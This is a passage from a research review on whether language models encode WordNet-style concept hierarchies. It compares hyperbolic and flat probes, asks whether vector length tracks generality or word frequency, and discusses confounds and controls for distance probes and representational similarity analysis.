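$$\operatorname{arsinh}\left(\sinh\lVert x\rVert\cdot\frac{\lVert BAx\rVert}{\lVert x\rVert}\right)$$

where arsinh is the inverse of sinh. Suppose *BA* shrinks an input to a tenth of its length. For an input of length 1, LoRA adds a vector of length 0.10 and HypLoRA one of length 0.12. For an input of length 5, LoRA adds 0.5 and HypLoRA 2.7. HypLoRA therefore gives long inputs a disproportionately large correction.

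The original paper explains the gains by terms that depend on the length of the input embedding, and it interprets length as a sign of a token's place in a hierarchy. That interpretation relies on its finding that rarer and more specific tokens have longer embeddings, but this pattern might reflect frequency alone. The dependence on length may therefore be useful for reasons unrelated to hierarchies, and a flat method with a similar dependence would be a better control than ordinary LoRA.

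### Models trained to be hyperbolic

Other researchers build hyperbolic geometry into a model from the start or retrain an existing model to use it. In *Language Models as Hierarchy Encoders* (2024), He and colleagues retrained text encoders so that their outputs form a hierarchy in a Poincaré ball. One part of the training loss brings related concepts together, and another places parent concepts closer to the center than their children. In *Hierarchical Mamba Meets Hyperbolic Geometry* (2026), Patil and colleagues report that a hyperbolic model outperformed flat ones at predicting relations in four linguistic and medical hierarchies. In *HELM* (2025), He, Anand and colleagues carry out all of a language model's operations in hyperbolic space.

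Models trained with hyperbolic layers can show that hyperbolic geometry is useful, but not that ordinary models develop it without being trained to. *Multi-Hop Reasoning for Question Answering with Hyperbolic Representations* (2025) compares a flat and a hyperbolic layer added to T5, an older language model from Google. With the hyperbolic layer, the share of exactly correct answers rose from 44.4% to 46.9% on one set of questions and from 22.9% to 28.3% on another. This is fairly good evidence that the hyperbolic layer helps, but because the researchers trained that layer, we can't learn much from the result about the geometry T5 already had.

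Training in hyperbolic space doesn't guarantee a clearly hyperbolic representation either. Kim, Kim and Jang (2026), in *Is the Geometry Doing the Work?*, examined seven published models that represent images and text in hyperbolic space. All seven placed their points near the center of the space, where curvature has little effect on distances. In two of the models, the median hyperbolic distance differed from the corresponding flat distance by only 0.1% to 0.2%.

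The models were also supposed to use entailment cones, in which the cone for a general concept contains the more specific concepts. Kim and colleagues found that the cones had become so wide that they contained almost everything. Lowering the curvature widens the cones, which lets a model satisfy the training objective without learning which concept is more general. Kim and colleagues also found no reliable sign that child concepts were further from the center than their own parents. But their test would probably have missed a small effect, because an effect had to be about 13.5 percentage points for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

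### A fair comparison

None of these studies compares flat and hyperbolic probes on a taxonomy well enough to settle the question. To do so, a study should give both probes the same number of dimensions and parameters, tune them equally carefully, and prepare the activations in the same way. It should also test both ordinary and squared distances in each space, since squaring suits flat space and may handicap hyperbolic space. The probes should be trained to predict distances between WordNet concepts, with some concepts held out for the final test.

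Even then, a hyperbolic probe might do better only because hyperbolic space has more room for any tree when there are very few dimensions. When Bansal and Benton embedded WordNet directly, flat space needed about 50 dimensions to match hyperbolic space. A hyperbolic probe could therefore do better at five dimensions even if the model stores its taxonomy in a completely flat arrangement. Repeating the comparison with, say, 5, 50 and 500 dimensions would be more informative.

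Researchers could test this with an artificial control. They could build a Pythagorean embedding of the same WordNet concepts, which is flat by design, add noise and fit both probes to it. If the hyperbolic probe outperforms the flat one by as much as it does on the real model, its advantage comes from the probe itself and not from any curvature in the model.

Targets without branches would make another good control. The months of the year form a circle and numbers form a line, so a probe that benefits from matching branches should have no advantage on either. If the hyperbolic probe had an equally large advantage on these targets, that would suggest hyperbolic distance is just easier to train or more flexible, as the results on PrOntoQA's unbranched chains already hint. Curvature would become a serious explanation if the hyperbolic probe still did better on new concepts at several hundred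 dimensions, but only on branching targets.

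## Does vector length measure generality or word frequency?

Researchers often treat a vector's length as a sign of how general its concept is, with *animal* near the origin and *owl* further out. If this is right, length indicates which end of the hierarchy is the top, which distances between concepts do not. The HypLoRA paper by Yang and colleagues relies on this interpretation. But length also varies with how often a word occurs, and general words are often common ones.

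### Why length might grow with depth

Both the hyperbolic and the orthogonal account predict that specific concepts lie farther from the center than general ones. In Poincaré embeddings, general nouns tend to be near the center. *RAP* (2026), a method for reducing the dimensions of hyperbolic vectors, treats distance from the center as the coordinate that encodes depth in the hierarchy, and preserves that distance exactly. In its example, a small tree of animals including *dog*, *eagle*, *salmon* and *bee*, concepts of equal depth lie on the same ring around the center.

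In Park and colleagues' account, a child's vector is also never shorter than its parent's, because the increment that turns the parent's vector into the child's is at right angles to the parent's vector. Suppose the *animal* vector has length 3 and the increment to *bird* has length 4. The *bird* vector then has length √(3² + 4²) = 5, and a further increment of length 12 gives *owl* a length of 13. But the theory doesn't fix the length of each increment, so the *plant* vector could have length 6 and be longer than *bird*, even though *plant* is higher in the tree.

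This prediction concerns concept vectors and is weaker for the vectors of single words. In Park and colleagues' theory, a word vector's dot product with the vector of any concept the word belongs to equals the concept vector's squared length. The word vector must therefore be at least as long as the concept vector. In the example, the vector for the word *owl* must have a length of at least 13 and the vector for *animal* at least 3, but the *animal* vector could still be longer because of components unrelated to the taxonomy.

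Another problem is that averaging shortens estimated concept vectors. If *N* words have perpendicular vectors of length 1, their average has length 1/√*N*, or 0.14 for 50 words and 0.04 for 500. A parent's word set is at least as large as its child's, so the parent's average would usually be shorter even if we shuffled the vectors among the words. Finding that vectors get longer with depth is therefore informative only if the averages use equal numbers of words.

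The co-occurrence formula that Nava and Wyart fitted doesn't predict any growth in vector length, because it gives all word vectors the same length when they keep all their dimensions. Real word vectors do differ in length, and researchers were studying the reasons before language models took their current form.

### Frequency and consistent use

Schakel and Wilson (2015), in *Measuring Word Significance using Distributed Representations of Words*, trained word2vec on the titles and abstracts of about 29,000 physics papers. Month names were a convenient test because most of them appeared in the same context, the date of a conference or school. Among these months, vector length rose with frequency, from 3.83 for a month with 11 occurrences to 5.95 for *June* with 73. But *may*, which was mostly a verb and appeared in all kinds of sentences, had a length of only 2.23 with 2,229 occurrences.

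Schakel and Wilson argue that each occurrence of a word moves the word's vector towards its context. These moves add up when the contexts are alike and partly cancel when they differ. Across the vocabulary, length rose with frequency up to about 30 occurrences and then fell. The most common word, *the*, had a length of 1.49.

*Controlled Experiments for Word Embeddings* (2015) separated the effect of frequency from that of context. From each real word, such as *protestant*, it created several invented words with the same distribution of neighbors but different frequencies. The lengths of their vectors varied with frequency, so frequency has an effect of its own. But ranking the real words by the vector lengths of their invented versions gave much the same order at different frequencies, so context also matters.

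Whether common words have longer or shorter vectors than rare ones depends on the method. *From Frequency to Meaning* (2010) points out that common words have longer vectors when the coordinates are raw counts of a word's neighbors.

### Length as information gain

Oyama, Yokoi and Shimodaira (2022), in *Norm of Word Embedding Encodes Information Gain*, worked out what length measures in word2vec. A word's information gain is how much seeing it changes our expectations about the words nearby:

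$$\mathrm{KL}(w)=\sum_{c}P(c\mid w)\log\frac{P(c\mid w)}{P(c)}$$

P(*c*) is how common the neighbor *c* is overall, and P(*c*|*w*) is how common it is near *w*. In their corpus of 17 million words, *the* had an information gain of 0.04. *Dasyprocta* and *stenella*, which name a genus of rodents and a genus of dolphins, had gains above 10.

For example, suppose a language has eight equally common neighbors. *Animal* appears equally often with four of them, *bird* with two of those four and *owl* with one. Their information gains are log 2 = 0.69, log 4 = 1.39 and log 8 = 2.08.

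Word2vec predicts a word's neighbors from its vector. A vector near the average predicts roughly the overall distribution, and moving it away changes the predictions. For small changes, information gain grows with the square of the distance moved, so Oyama and colleagues get

$$2\,\mathrm{KL}(w)\approx (u_w-\bar u)^{\top}G\,(u_w-\bar u)$$

where *u*_w is the word's vector, *ū* is the average vector weighted by word frequency, and *G* is the covariance matrix of the neighbors' vectors. The right side is a squared length in rescaled coordinates. Even without the rescaling, the relation was close to a straight line. Among words with more than 1,000 occurrences, information gain accounted for 83% of the variation in squared length.

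For the eight neighbors, the formula gives squared lengths of 1.39, 2.77 and 4.16 for *animal*, *bird* and *owl*. These gains are too large for the approximation to be accurate, but squared length grows by the same amount at each level, as it does in a Pythagorean embedding. A model that only predicts neighbors can therefore produce the pattern that both geometric accounts predict.

Information gain is a confound in one sense but a sign of generality in another. People don't use a general word like *animal* everywhere they use *owl*, *trout* or any other animal name. If they did, the neighbors of *animal* would be a mixture of the neighbors of those names. The information gain of such a mixture is never higher than the weighted average of its parts, so the general word would usually have the shorter vector.

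### Where frequency and generality disagree

Frequency would be a good measure of generality if it were proportional to how much a word covers. *Zipf's Law and Avoidance of Excessive Synonymy* (2007) proposes this and gives examples from a Russian frequency dictionary. The names for kinds of tree have a combined frequency close to that of the word for *tree*, and the same pattern roughly holds for flowers. The paper calls this a methodological sketch, not a systematic study. The rule clearly fails for more general words in English, since *organism* would have to be as common as all the names of plants and animals combined.

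The main reason is that people prefer categories in the middle of the hierarchy. Psychologists call this middle level the basic level, a term from experiments Eleanor Rosch and colleagues published in 1976. *Is it a Fruit, an Apple or a Granny Smith?* (Hollink, Bilgin and van Ossenbruggen, 2019) summarizes the findings. Shown a picture of a golden delicious, people say "apple" rather than "fruit" or "golden delicious". They confirm that something is a chair faster than they confirm that it is furniture. They list many more properties for *car* than for *vehicle*, but only a few more for *sports car* than for *car*.

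*Dog* is a basic-level word, so it is much more common than *canine* or *mammal*, even though it is more specific than both. If length measures generality, *mammal* should have the shortest vector and *dog* the longest. If common words have short vectors, *dog* should have the shortest.

In Yang and colleagues' theory, distance from the center reflects word frequency rather than generality. To connect word frequencies with hyperbolic space, they assume that frequency falls exponentially with distance from the center. A word that is 100 times as common as another then lies log 100 ≈ 4.6 closer to the center, whichever of the two is more general. This places *dog* above *mammal* in the hierarchy because *dog* is the more common word.

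A short vector for *dog* wouldn't prove that frequency alone is responsible, because basic-level words also tend to have more senses. *Dog* is a verb as well as a noun, and the mixture of contexts could shorten its vector as it did for *may*. A good comparison has to match words for number of senses too.

### Choosing the hypernym when it is the rarer word

Linguists have tried to detect generality from word statistics for a long time, and they ran into the same confound. *Chasing Hypernyms in Vector Spaces with Entropy* introduced a measure called SLQS, which looks at how general a word's contexts are. *Dog* often appears with *bark*, which goes with few other nouns, while *animal* appears with words like *move*, which go with many. The entropy of a context word is high if it appears with many different words about equally often. For each word *w*, let E(*w*) be the median entropy of the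 contexts most strongly associated with it. Then

$$\mathrm{SLQS}(w_1,w_2)=1-\frac{E(w_1)}{E(w_2)}$$

A negative value means that *w*₁ is the more general word. If the median is 5 for *animal* and 4 for *dog*, SLQS(*animal*, *dog*) is −0.25, which correctly makes *animal* the hypernym.

A simpler version, SLQS Row, compares the entropies of the two words themselves. *Hypernyms under Siege*, by Shwartz, Santus and Schlechtweg, compared many measures that, like these, learn nothing from labeled examples, and concluded that they are more robust than trained classifiers, though usually less accurate. But a frequent word has had more chances to appear with different neighbors, which alone raises its measured entropy. *More than just Frequency?* (2021) found that SLQS Row and two other popular measures largely make the same predictions, and that those predictions correlate strongly with simply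 choosing the more frequent word.

Oyama and colleagues tested vector length and these measures on 8,158 hypernym-hyponym pairs from four existing datasets. They split the pairs by whether the hypernym or the hyponym was more frequent in their corpus. When the hyponym is more frequent, as with *mammal* and *dog*, choosing the more frequent word as the hypernym is always wrong.

Oyama and colleagues also tried to correct for frequency. A word that occurs once has at most 20 neighbors within ten positions, so its contexts look very specific whatever it means. They estimated this error for information gain by shuffling the words of the whole corpus, which removes real associations but leaves each word's frequency unchanged. They then subtracted the information gain that remained. Retraining the vectors on shuffled text would have taken too long, so for vector length they grouped words of similar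 frequency and subtracted a value near the bottom of each group's range. The table shows the percentage of correct choices, averaged over the four datasets.

| Word chosen as the hypernym | Hypernym more frequent | Hypernym rarer | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| More frequent word | 100 | 0 | 50 |
| SLQS Row | 95 | 14 | 54 |
| SLQS | 83 | 43 | 63 |
| Lower information gain | 96 | 18 | 57 |
| Shorter vector | 94 | 25 | 59 |
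| SLQS, corrected | 50 | 69 | 60 |
| Lower information gain, corrected | 66 | 63 | 64 |
| Shorter vector, corrected | 76 | 62 | 69 |

Without the correction, length mostly follows frequency. When the hypernym is the rarer word, choosing the shorter vector as the hypernym is right only 25% of the time, much worse than guessing. After the correction it is right 62% of the time, so length carries some information about generality beyond frequency. The effect is modest, and accuracy ranged from 55% to 75% across the datasets.

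The correction is also imperfect. Corrected length still does better when the hypernym is the more frequent word, while corrected SLQS does better when it is the rarer one. This suggests that the subtraction removed too little of the frequency effect from length and too much from SLQS.

This problem is hard to see in ordinary benchmarks because hypernyms are usually the more frequent words. The hypernym was the more frequent word in 67% of these pairs, so frequency alone would score 67% overall. Uncorrected length would score 72% and corrected length 70%. The correction seems to make length slightly worse if we look only at the overall score, although it removes much of the dependence on frequency.

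### Token lengths in language models

The evidence from language models is thinner. Yang and colleagues compared the average length of the input embeddings of four groups of words:

| | Function words (*to*, *is*, *and*) | Quantity words (*how*, *many*, *cost*) | Categories (*animal*, *fruit*, *color*) | Instances (*dog*, *apple*, *purple*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | 3.16 | 3.56 | 3.77 | 4.00 |
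| LLaMA-7B | 0.95 | 1.22 | 1.33 | 1.36 |
| LLaMA-13B | 1.03 | 1.43 | 1.49 | 1.50 |
| LLaMA3-8B | 0.35 | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.57 |

The order is the same in all four models, and Yang and colleagues take it as a sign of hierarchy. But the biggest difference in every model is between function words and nouns, and a function word such as *to* is not a hypernym of a noun such as *dog*. Only the last two columns concern is-a relations, and the difference between them is 14% for LLaMA3-8B, 6% for Gemma-7B, 3% for LLaMA-7B and 0.5% for LLaMA-13B. In both older LLaMA models, the longest of the five category vectors is longer than all eleven instance vectors.

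The category words were also two to three times as frequent as the instances, so frequency could explain the whole difference. Yang and colleagues counted these frequencies in sets of arithmetic problems, where *how* and *cost* are unusually common, rather than in the models' training text. They acknowledge that the link between frequency and length is a correlation and that its mechanism needs more study.

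Length doesn't always fall with frequency in language models either. Lopardo, Harish and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space*, examined two versions of OLMo-1B, a small model with public training data. One version uses the same vectors for input and output, and the other learns them separately. After 20 billion tokens of training, the lengths of the shared vectors and the separate output vectors rose with token frequency up to about 10,000 occurrences, then fell. The separate input vectors had hardly moved from their random starting values, and nearly all had lengths between 0.8 and 1.0.

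This rise and fall resembles what Schakel and Wilson found in word2vec. Oyama and colleagues attribute the short vectors of rare words to insufficient training. When the training text was Wikipedia, these words had short vectors after 10 passes through the text but not after 100. If the same holds for language models, a rare and specific word such as *pangolin* could have a shorter vector than *animal* because training has changed it less. The length of input vectors also depends on whether a model uses the same vectors for input and output, as Gemma does and Llama 3 doesn't, so the same measurement may mean different things in different models.

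Oyama and colleagues extended their theory to activations in the final layer of four language models, where information gain measures how far the model's prediction at one position in a text differs from a typical prediction. The fit was much weaker than for word2vec. The theory accounted for 56% of the variation in RoBERTa, 18% in BERT, 11% in Llama 2 and 5% in GPT-2. Whitening raised the figure to 43% for GPT-2 but lowered it to almost zero for BERT. Even if the fit were perfect, the length of an activation wouldn't measure a word's generality in a model like Llama 2, because the activation at *dog* is used to predict what comes after *dog*.

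### Normalization and the choice of origin

Transformers also discard much of the information in an activation's length. Before a model compares the final activation with the unembedding vectors, it applies layer normalization, which subtracts the mean of the coordinates and divides by their standard deviation. The activations (1, 3) and (2, 6) both become (−1, 1). Doubling an activation therefore leaves the model's prediction unchanged, so the final layer can't use length to tell *animal* from *owl*. Gemma and LLaMA skip the subtraction but still remove the length.

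Earlier layers usually normalize their inputs too, but length still matters indirectly. Each layer adds its output to the existing activation, and the same addition changes the direction of a long activation less than that of a short one. A long vector may therefore indicate only that later layers will change its direction slowly.

Unembedding vectors don't go through this normalization, but their lengths depend on an arbitrary origin. Suppose *animal* is at (1, 0) and *owl* is at (3, 0). If we subtract (3, 0) from every unembedding vector, the model's predictions stay the same. But *owl* is now at the origin and *animal* is at (−2, 0), so *animal* has become the longer vector.

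Studies measure vector length from different origins. Park and colleagues subtract the average over the vocabulary, counting each token once. Most tokens are rare, so rare words dominate this average. Oyama and colleagues weight the average by frequency, so common words such as *the* dominate. A word close to one average may be far from the other. In Schakel and Wilson's physics corpus, the average vector had a length of 1.37, almost as long as the vector for *the*, so moving the origin there could change the lengths substantially.

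A reflection can also move any point in a Poincaré embedding to the center without changing the training loss. Distance from the point for *entity*, WordNet's root, would therefore be a safer measure of depth than distance from the center.

### A test that controls for frequency

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have correlated vector length in a language model with WordNet depth while controlling for word frequency. Oyama and colleagues' test on word2vec comes closest, but it was limited to identifying the more general of two words, and it used one small corpus.

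A simple version would use partial correlation, which estimates how strongly length and depth are related among words of equal frequency. If *r*_LD, *r*_LF and *r*_DF are the correlations between length and depth, length and frequency, and depth and frequency, the partial correlation is

$$r_{LD\cdot F}=\frac{r_{LD}-r_{LF}\,r_{DF}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{LF}^2)(1-r_{DF}^2)}}$$

Suppose length has a correlation of 0.3 with depth and −0.6 with frequency, and depth has a correlation of −0.5 with frequency. The numerator of the partial correlation is 0.3 − (−0.6)(−0.5) = 0, so frequency would explain the entire relation between length and depth. This formula assumes linear relations, but the rise and fall in OLMo's output vectors is not linear. Comparing words of similar frequency would avoid this assumption.

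OLMo would be a good model for the test because researchers can count words in its training data. They could take single-token nouns with similar numbers of senses and compare each one with its own hypernyms, since depth means different things in different parts of WordNet. They should repeat the measurement with several origins and at several stages of training. Pairs in which the hyponym is a basic-level word would be especially useful. Hollink and colleagues have labeled 518 WordNet synsets as basic-level or not.

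Controlling for information gain as well as frequency would test whether length tracks depth for reasons other than these word statistics. If general words have short vectors because they carry little information about neighboring words, this control would remove the effect even though length does reflect generality. But if length still increased with depth among words of equal frequency and information gain, such statistics would not easily explain it, and the geometric accounts would gain support.

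## Can tree distances between concepts be recovered from activations?

To show that *bird* is closer to *fish* than to *tree*, the distances between a model's activations would have to follow the distances in the taxonomy, where *bird* is two links from *fish* and four from *tree*. A vector's length could at most show how general a concept is.

Distances can match the tree even if no direction in the vectors shows depth. Suppose a model places *plant*, *organism* and *animal* on a line at −1, 0 and 1. All three distances match the tree. But *organism* has depth 0 and the other two have depth 1, so a linear readout that rises from *organism* to *animal* has to fall from *organism* to *plant*. If the squared distances matched the tree distances exactly instead, *plant* and *animal* would lie at right angles as seen from *organism*, and the direction halfway between them would give the depth.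 In real models, the match is too rough to guarantee such a direction.

A model could also rotate the whole arrangement of concepts from one prompt to the next. The distances would stay the same, but a direction that measured depth or separated two branches in one prompt would measure something else in another. Conversely, a model could have clear directions for depth and branch while its raw distances mostly reflect something unrelated, such as word frequency.

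These questions therefore need different tools. A coordinate-style readout predicts a depth or a branch from one activation, while a distance probe predicts the number of links between two concepts. Representational similarity analysis (RSA), a method from neuroscience, correlates the distances between all pairs of activations with the distances between the same pairs in the taxonomy. The seven-node tree of organisms has 21 such pairs. The review *Representational geometry* explains that RSA appeals to brain researchers because comparing distances doesn't require them to match neurons to units of a model. RSA involves no training, so it can't overfit, but it counts every direction in the vectors, including those unrelated to the taxonomy.

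### The distance probe

Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, designed the distance probe for grammatical trees. They trained one matrix *B* for all sentences so that the squared distance ‖*B*(*h*₁ − *h*₂)‖² between two words' activations would be as close as possible to the number of links between the words in the tree. They divided each sentence's total error by the square of its number of words so that long sentences, which have many more word pairs, would not dominate the training.

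Hewitt's own account, *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, uses the sentence "The chef who went to the store was out of food". *Store* stands next to *was*, but it was the chef who was out of food, so *chef* is one link from *was* and *store* is four. *Chef* and *store* are three links apart. Suppose the activations have three coordinates:

| Word | Activation | After *B* |
|---|---|---|
| was | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0) |
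| chef | (1, 0, 5) | (1, 0) |
| store | (1, 1.73, 0) | (1, 1.73) |

The third coordinate might represent that a chef is a person. With it included, the squared distance is 26 between *chef* and *was* but only 4 between *store* and *was*, as if the store were out of food. A matrix *B* that drops the third coordinate gives squared distances of 1, 3 and 4, which match the tree distances.

The probe uses squared distances because they can represent a tree exactly in flat space, and Hewitt reports that they also worked considerably better in practice. Researchers then recover the tree's links by choosing the set that connects all the words with the smallest total distance. *A Tale of a Probe and a Parser* (2020) points out that this choice depends only on the order of the distances, so the probe can get the links right even when its distances are distorted.

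The recovered tree has no top, because distance is the same in both directions. Hewitt and Manning therefore trained a second probe to make the squared length of *Bh* equal the word's depth. Both probes worked on ELMo and BERT but not on simple baselines. Chen and colleagues later built the hyperbolic version. Researchers still use the original method on current models; for example, *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance* (2026) uses 64-dimensional probes.

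### From grammar to WordNet

Orhan and colleagues applied the distance probe to concepts, in the most direct test so far of whether activations contain WordNet's distances. For each noun synset, they looked for a word that belongs to no other synset. When a word stayed ambiguous, they removed its most specific senses, because a word without context is more likely to have its general meaning. This eliminated 9,593 synsets. They kept only nouns that occur in LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobook recordings, so that they could test speech models on the same words. This left 35,352 synset-word pairs, about three times as many as Nava and Wyart used, partly because a word could have more than one token.

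They trained 200-dimensional probes for scoring and two-dimensional ones for drawing maps. The score is the correlation between the probe's distances and the number of WordNet links, calculated on held-out words at each model's best layer. (The methods section describes it as a Spearman rank correlation, though the table of scores has the label "pearson".)

| Model | Numbers per activation | Score |
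|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M | 512 | 0.118 |
| Pythia 160M | 768 | 0.166 |
| Pythia 410M | 1,024 | 0.22 |
| Pythia 1B | 2,048 | 0.27 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 2,048 | 0.29 |
| Llama 2 7B | 4,096 | 0.42 |
| Llama 2 13B | 5,120 | 0.415 |

Scores were low in the first layers, highest in the middle and lower again towards the end. The peak was broad, with at least 34 of the 40 layers of Llama 2 13B reaching 80% of the model's best score. Orhan and colleagues conclude that a model needs several layers to combine the tokens of a name and place the result among other concepts. The score also rose as Pythia 1B trained on more text.

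The increase in scores with model size is harder to interpret, because larger models have longer activations, which give the probe more parameters. The probe has about 100,000 parameters for Pythia 70M and about a million for Llama 2 13B. Pythia 1B and 1.4B have activations of the same length, and their scores differ by only 0.02. Reducing all the models' activations to the same number of dimensions before training the probes would show how much of the increase comes from the models rather than from the larger probes.

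The same kind of probe scored 0.82 on grammatical trees in Llama 2 13B, twice its score on WordNet. The two probes use different parts of the activation. Orhan and colleagues measured the overlap between their 200-dimensional subspaces on a scale from 0 to 1 and found values between 0.038 and 0.042. Two random subspaces of this size would overlap by 200/5,120, or 0.039, so the WordNet and grammatical subspaces overlap about as much as would be expected by chance.

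### What a correlation of 0.41 means

A correlation of 0.41 is well above zero, but it accounts for only about 17% of the variation, so the tree is far from recovered. The correlation also depends very little on individual parent-child links, because they make up fewer than one in 3,000 of the test pairs. The test set contained a fifth of the words, about 7,000, which form about 25 million pairs.

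A probe can therefore score well without recovering any links. Suppose a probe only distinguishes plants from animals in the tree of organisms, with the root removed. It gives every pair within a group the same short distance and every pair across groups the same long one. Its rank correlation with the tree distances is 0.84, although it can't identify whether *flower* is linked to *plant* or to *tree*.

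The maps from the two-dimensional probes suggest that broad categories contribute much of the score in real models too. In a map of 607 mammals from Pythia 1.4B, the centers of large groups such as primates and carnivores were well placed, but the smaller groups and the exact links were not. Orhan and colleagues attribute this to two dimensions having too little room. The maps also include the words used for training, so they overstate how well the probe works.

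Depth could contribute to the score as well. The distance between two concepts is the sum of their depths minus twice the depth of their nearest common ancestor:

$$d(a,b)=\text{depth}(a)+\text{depth}(b)-2\,\text{depth}(\text{common ancestor})$$

Two nouns picked at random from WordNet usually have a common ancestor near the top, so the tree distance between them is mostly the sum of their depths. A probe could predict part of this distance by distinguishing technical terms, which tend to be deep, from everyday ones, without representing which concepts are related. Comparing only pairs with the same two depths would remove this effect, but Orhan and colleagues don't report such a comparison.

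On the other hand, the score may understate how well the activations represent close relatives. If Nava and Wyart are right, most of the information about the hierarchy is in pairs one or two links apart, and these hardly affect the correlation. Orhan and colleagues acknowledge that an exact distance from *dog* to *river* matters less for a model than an exact distance from *dog* to *cat*. They also trained a contrastive probe, which only has to put linked concepts closer together than unlinked ones. It ranked the true neighbors higher than the distance probe did. A score based on this ranking is better suited to studying individual links.

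The co-occurrence account also suggests that broad categories should form first during training, because word vectors acquire the strongest directions first. Orhan and colleagues looked for this order and didn't find it. *Dog* and *feline*, for example, separated no later than the main groups of mammals. But this test appears to have used a speech model, and speech models turned out to capture meaning poorly.

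### Shared words

WordNet often names a child by adding a word to its parent's name, as in *dog* and *hunting dog*. A probe could place these two close together just because they share a word. Orhan and colleagues demonstrated this problem using speech models that could not have learned what English words mean. A model trained on French speech scored 0.126 on recordings of the English nouns, compared with 0.147 for a model of the same size trained on English. Models trained on music scored 0.07 to 0.08. They conclude that most of the speech models' scores come from sound.

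The French model also scored slightly higher than Pythia 70M, the smallest text model, so shared words could explain all of the weakest text score. They are less likely to explain the 0.41 for Llama 2, but their effect could be larger in text models than in speech models, because two recordings of *dog* differ a little, whereas a text model receives exactly the same token both times. The simplest control would be to rescore the models without the pairs whose names share a word, but Orhan and colleagues don't report this for the text models.

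### Memorized categories

Another problem is better known from programs that classify pairs of words as hypernym and hyponym. In 2015, Levy and colleagues showed that such a classifier often ignores the relation between the two words, and they called this lexical memorization. *Improving Hypernymy Detection with an Integrated Path-based and Distributional Method* (2016) gives an example. If the training pairs include *dog*–*animal*, *cat*–*animal* and *cow*–*animal*, the classifier may learn that *animal* is usually a hypernym and then accept any new pair that contains it.

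The usual remedy is to split the data so that training and test pairs have no words in common. This shrinks the dataset, because any pair with one word in each set must be discarded. In the 2016 study, it reduced the data from 70,679 pairs to 28,295. *RankAlign* (2025) tried a weaker and a stronger version. Its data had only 44 different hypernyms, so it reserved ten of them, including *vehicle* and *musical instrument*, for testing. The stronger version also separated the hyponyms, which left 419 test pairs instead of about 1,000.

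Testing a distance probe only on new words rules out memorization of those words' positions in the tree, but not of their categories' positions. Orhan and colleagues put about 20% of every category in the test set, which let them measure how well the models represent each category. However, this meant the probe had already trained on most of the dogs when it was tested on a new one. If the activation for *whippet* is similar to those for other dogs, the probe can map it to the position it learned for dogs. The activations might therefore contain only a loose grouping by similarity, with the probe supplying the distances between groups.

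A stricter test would hold out a whole subtree. Researchers could train the probe without any birds and then check the distances it predicts among *owl*, *finch* and *eagle*. A probe trained on mammals and furniture should also work for birds if the model represents tree distance the same way everywhere, but it should do much worse if it has memorized a location for each category. Comparing it with a second probe, trained on a taxonomy with randomly reassigned words, would not reveal this memorization. A random taxonomy gives similar words unrelated places, so the second probe should fail on new words, and even a probe that only memorizes categories would beat it.

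### Comparisons with nothing trained

RSA avoids these training problems, but nobody appears to have used it to compare a current model's activations with WordNet distances across thousands of nouns. Nava and Wyart's test on middle layers comes closest, but it used small trees of 15 concepts. When Orhan and colleagues mapped Llama 2 13B's activations without their probe, the map showed a rough division into large categories and many small clusters in no clear order. It resembled WordNet's organization only after they applied the probe.

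*CALE* (2025) compares untransformed distances with WordNet using Wu–Palmer similarity, which is high when two synsets have a deep common ancestor relative to their own depth. For different senses of the same word, the correlation between this similarity and vector distance was about 0.2. But the vectors come from models trained to separate word senses, so the result isn't evidence about ordinary language models.

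Other recent studies use RSA with a different standard. *From Associations to Activations* (2026) compares each layer with the associations that models produce when prompted with a word. *Vocabulary embeddings organize linguistic structure early in language model training* (Papadimitriou and Prince, 2025) compares the token vectors of Pythia 12B and OLMo 7B with people's ratings of word pairs. The match with one set of ratings came close to its final level within the first 10,000 training steps. The vectors matched ratings of similarity much better than ratings of relatedness, so words for similar things were closer together than words for things that merely go together, such as *coffee* and *cup*. This suggests that the vectors reflect something like a taxonomy more than direct co-occurrence. However, similar words also tend to appear near many of the same words, so indirect co-occurrence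 could have the same effect.

Raw distances also reflect other properties of words. Papadimitriou and Prince found that words of similar frequency moved closer together throughout training. *The Representational Alignment between Humans and Language Models* (2025) attributes much of the match between human judgments and models' distances to concreteness, which is high for things people can see or touch. Concreteness would be a serious confound in comparisons with WordNet, because WordNet's first division below *entity* is between physical and abstract entities. A model that represented only concreteness would match some of WordNet's distances.

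Sobotka, Goliakova and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Taxonomies*, removed most of these confounds by inventing a taxonomy, a tree with three levels of branching and eight made-up entities at the bottom. Entities on the same branch shared made-up properties, described in sentences such as "bisder gruffles deakly" that never named the categories. The researchers mixed these sentences into the ordinary training text of Pythia and OLMo 2 models for 5,000 steps.

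They then calculated the cosine similarity between activations at the end of each entity's name, without using a probe. Entities with a deeper common category had more similar activations. A clustering method that repeatedly pairs the closest groups recovered the whole tree from OLMo 2 1B and almost the whole tree from Pythia 160M. The method failed on both models before the extra training. It always produces a balanced tree, but eight entities can be arranged in such a tree in 315 ways, so a perfect match is unlikely to be luck.

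Co-occurrence can explain this result, since entities in the same category appeared with the same properties. The result can't come from shared words, because no two names ended in the same token, or from anything the models had learned earlier about real categories. The experiment therefore supports the view that ordinary next-token training turns shared contexts into tree-like distances. However, a tidy tree of eight entities that appears in 2% to 4% of the training text is a much easier case than WordNet.

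### Trees that a model has to use

*H-Probes* studies trees that exist only in the prompt. Each prompt contains a drawing of a small tree with randomly numbered nodes, and the model must write the shortest path between two or three of them. For example, node 5 might be at the top with 0 and 3 below it, 6 and 2 below 0, and 4 and 1 below 3. The path from 6 to 1 is then 6, 0, 5, 3, 1. The numbers change places from prompt to prompt, so neither word meaning nor co-occurrence in the training text can reveal the tree.

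The researchers collected the activations at each node of the written path and reduced them to their ten main directions of variation. They trained one probe to predict distances between nodes, using ordinary rather than squared distance, and another to find a single direction for depth. The best distance probe on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, which solved 88.5% of the problems, was typically off by about 0.6 links. The error was about 1.1 links for the 1.5-billion-parameter version, which solved 22.7%. Both probes did worse after the researchers shuffled the nodes.

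The researchers trained both probes on trees with one or two levels below the top, then tested them on trees with three or four. The distance probe still worked well, but the depth probe's correlation was only about 0.2 to 0.3. They suggest that a model can represent distance through the local arrangement of nodes, whereas depth needs a stable reference to the top of the tree. If so, the model would encode tree distances without having a reliable direction for depth.

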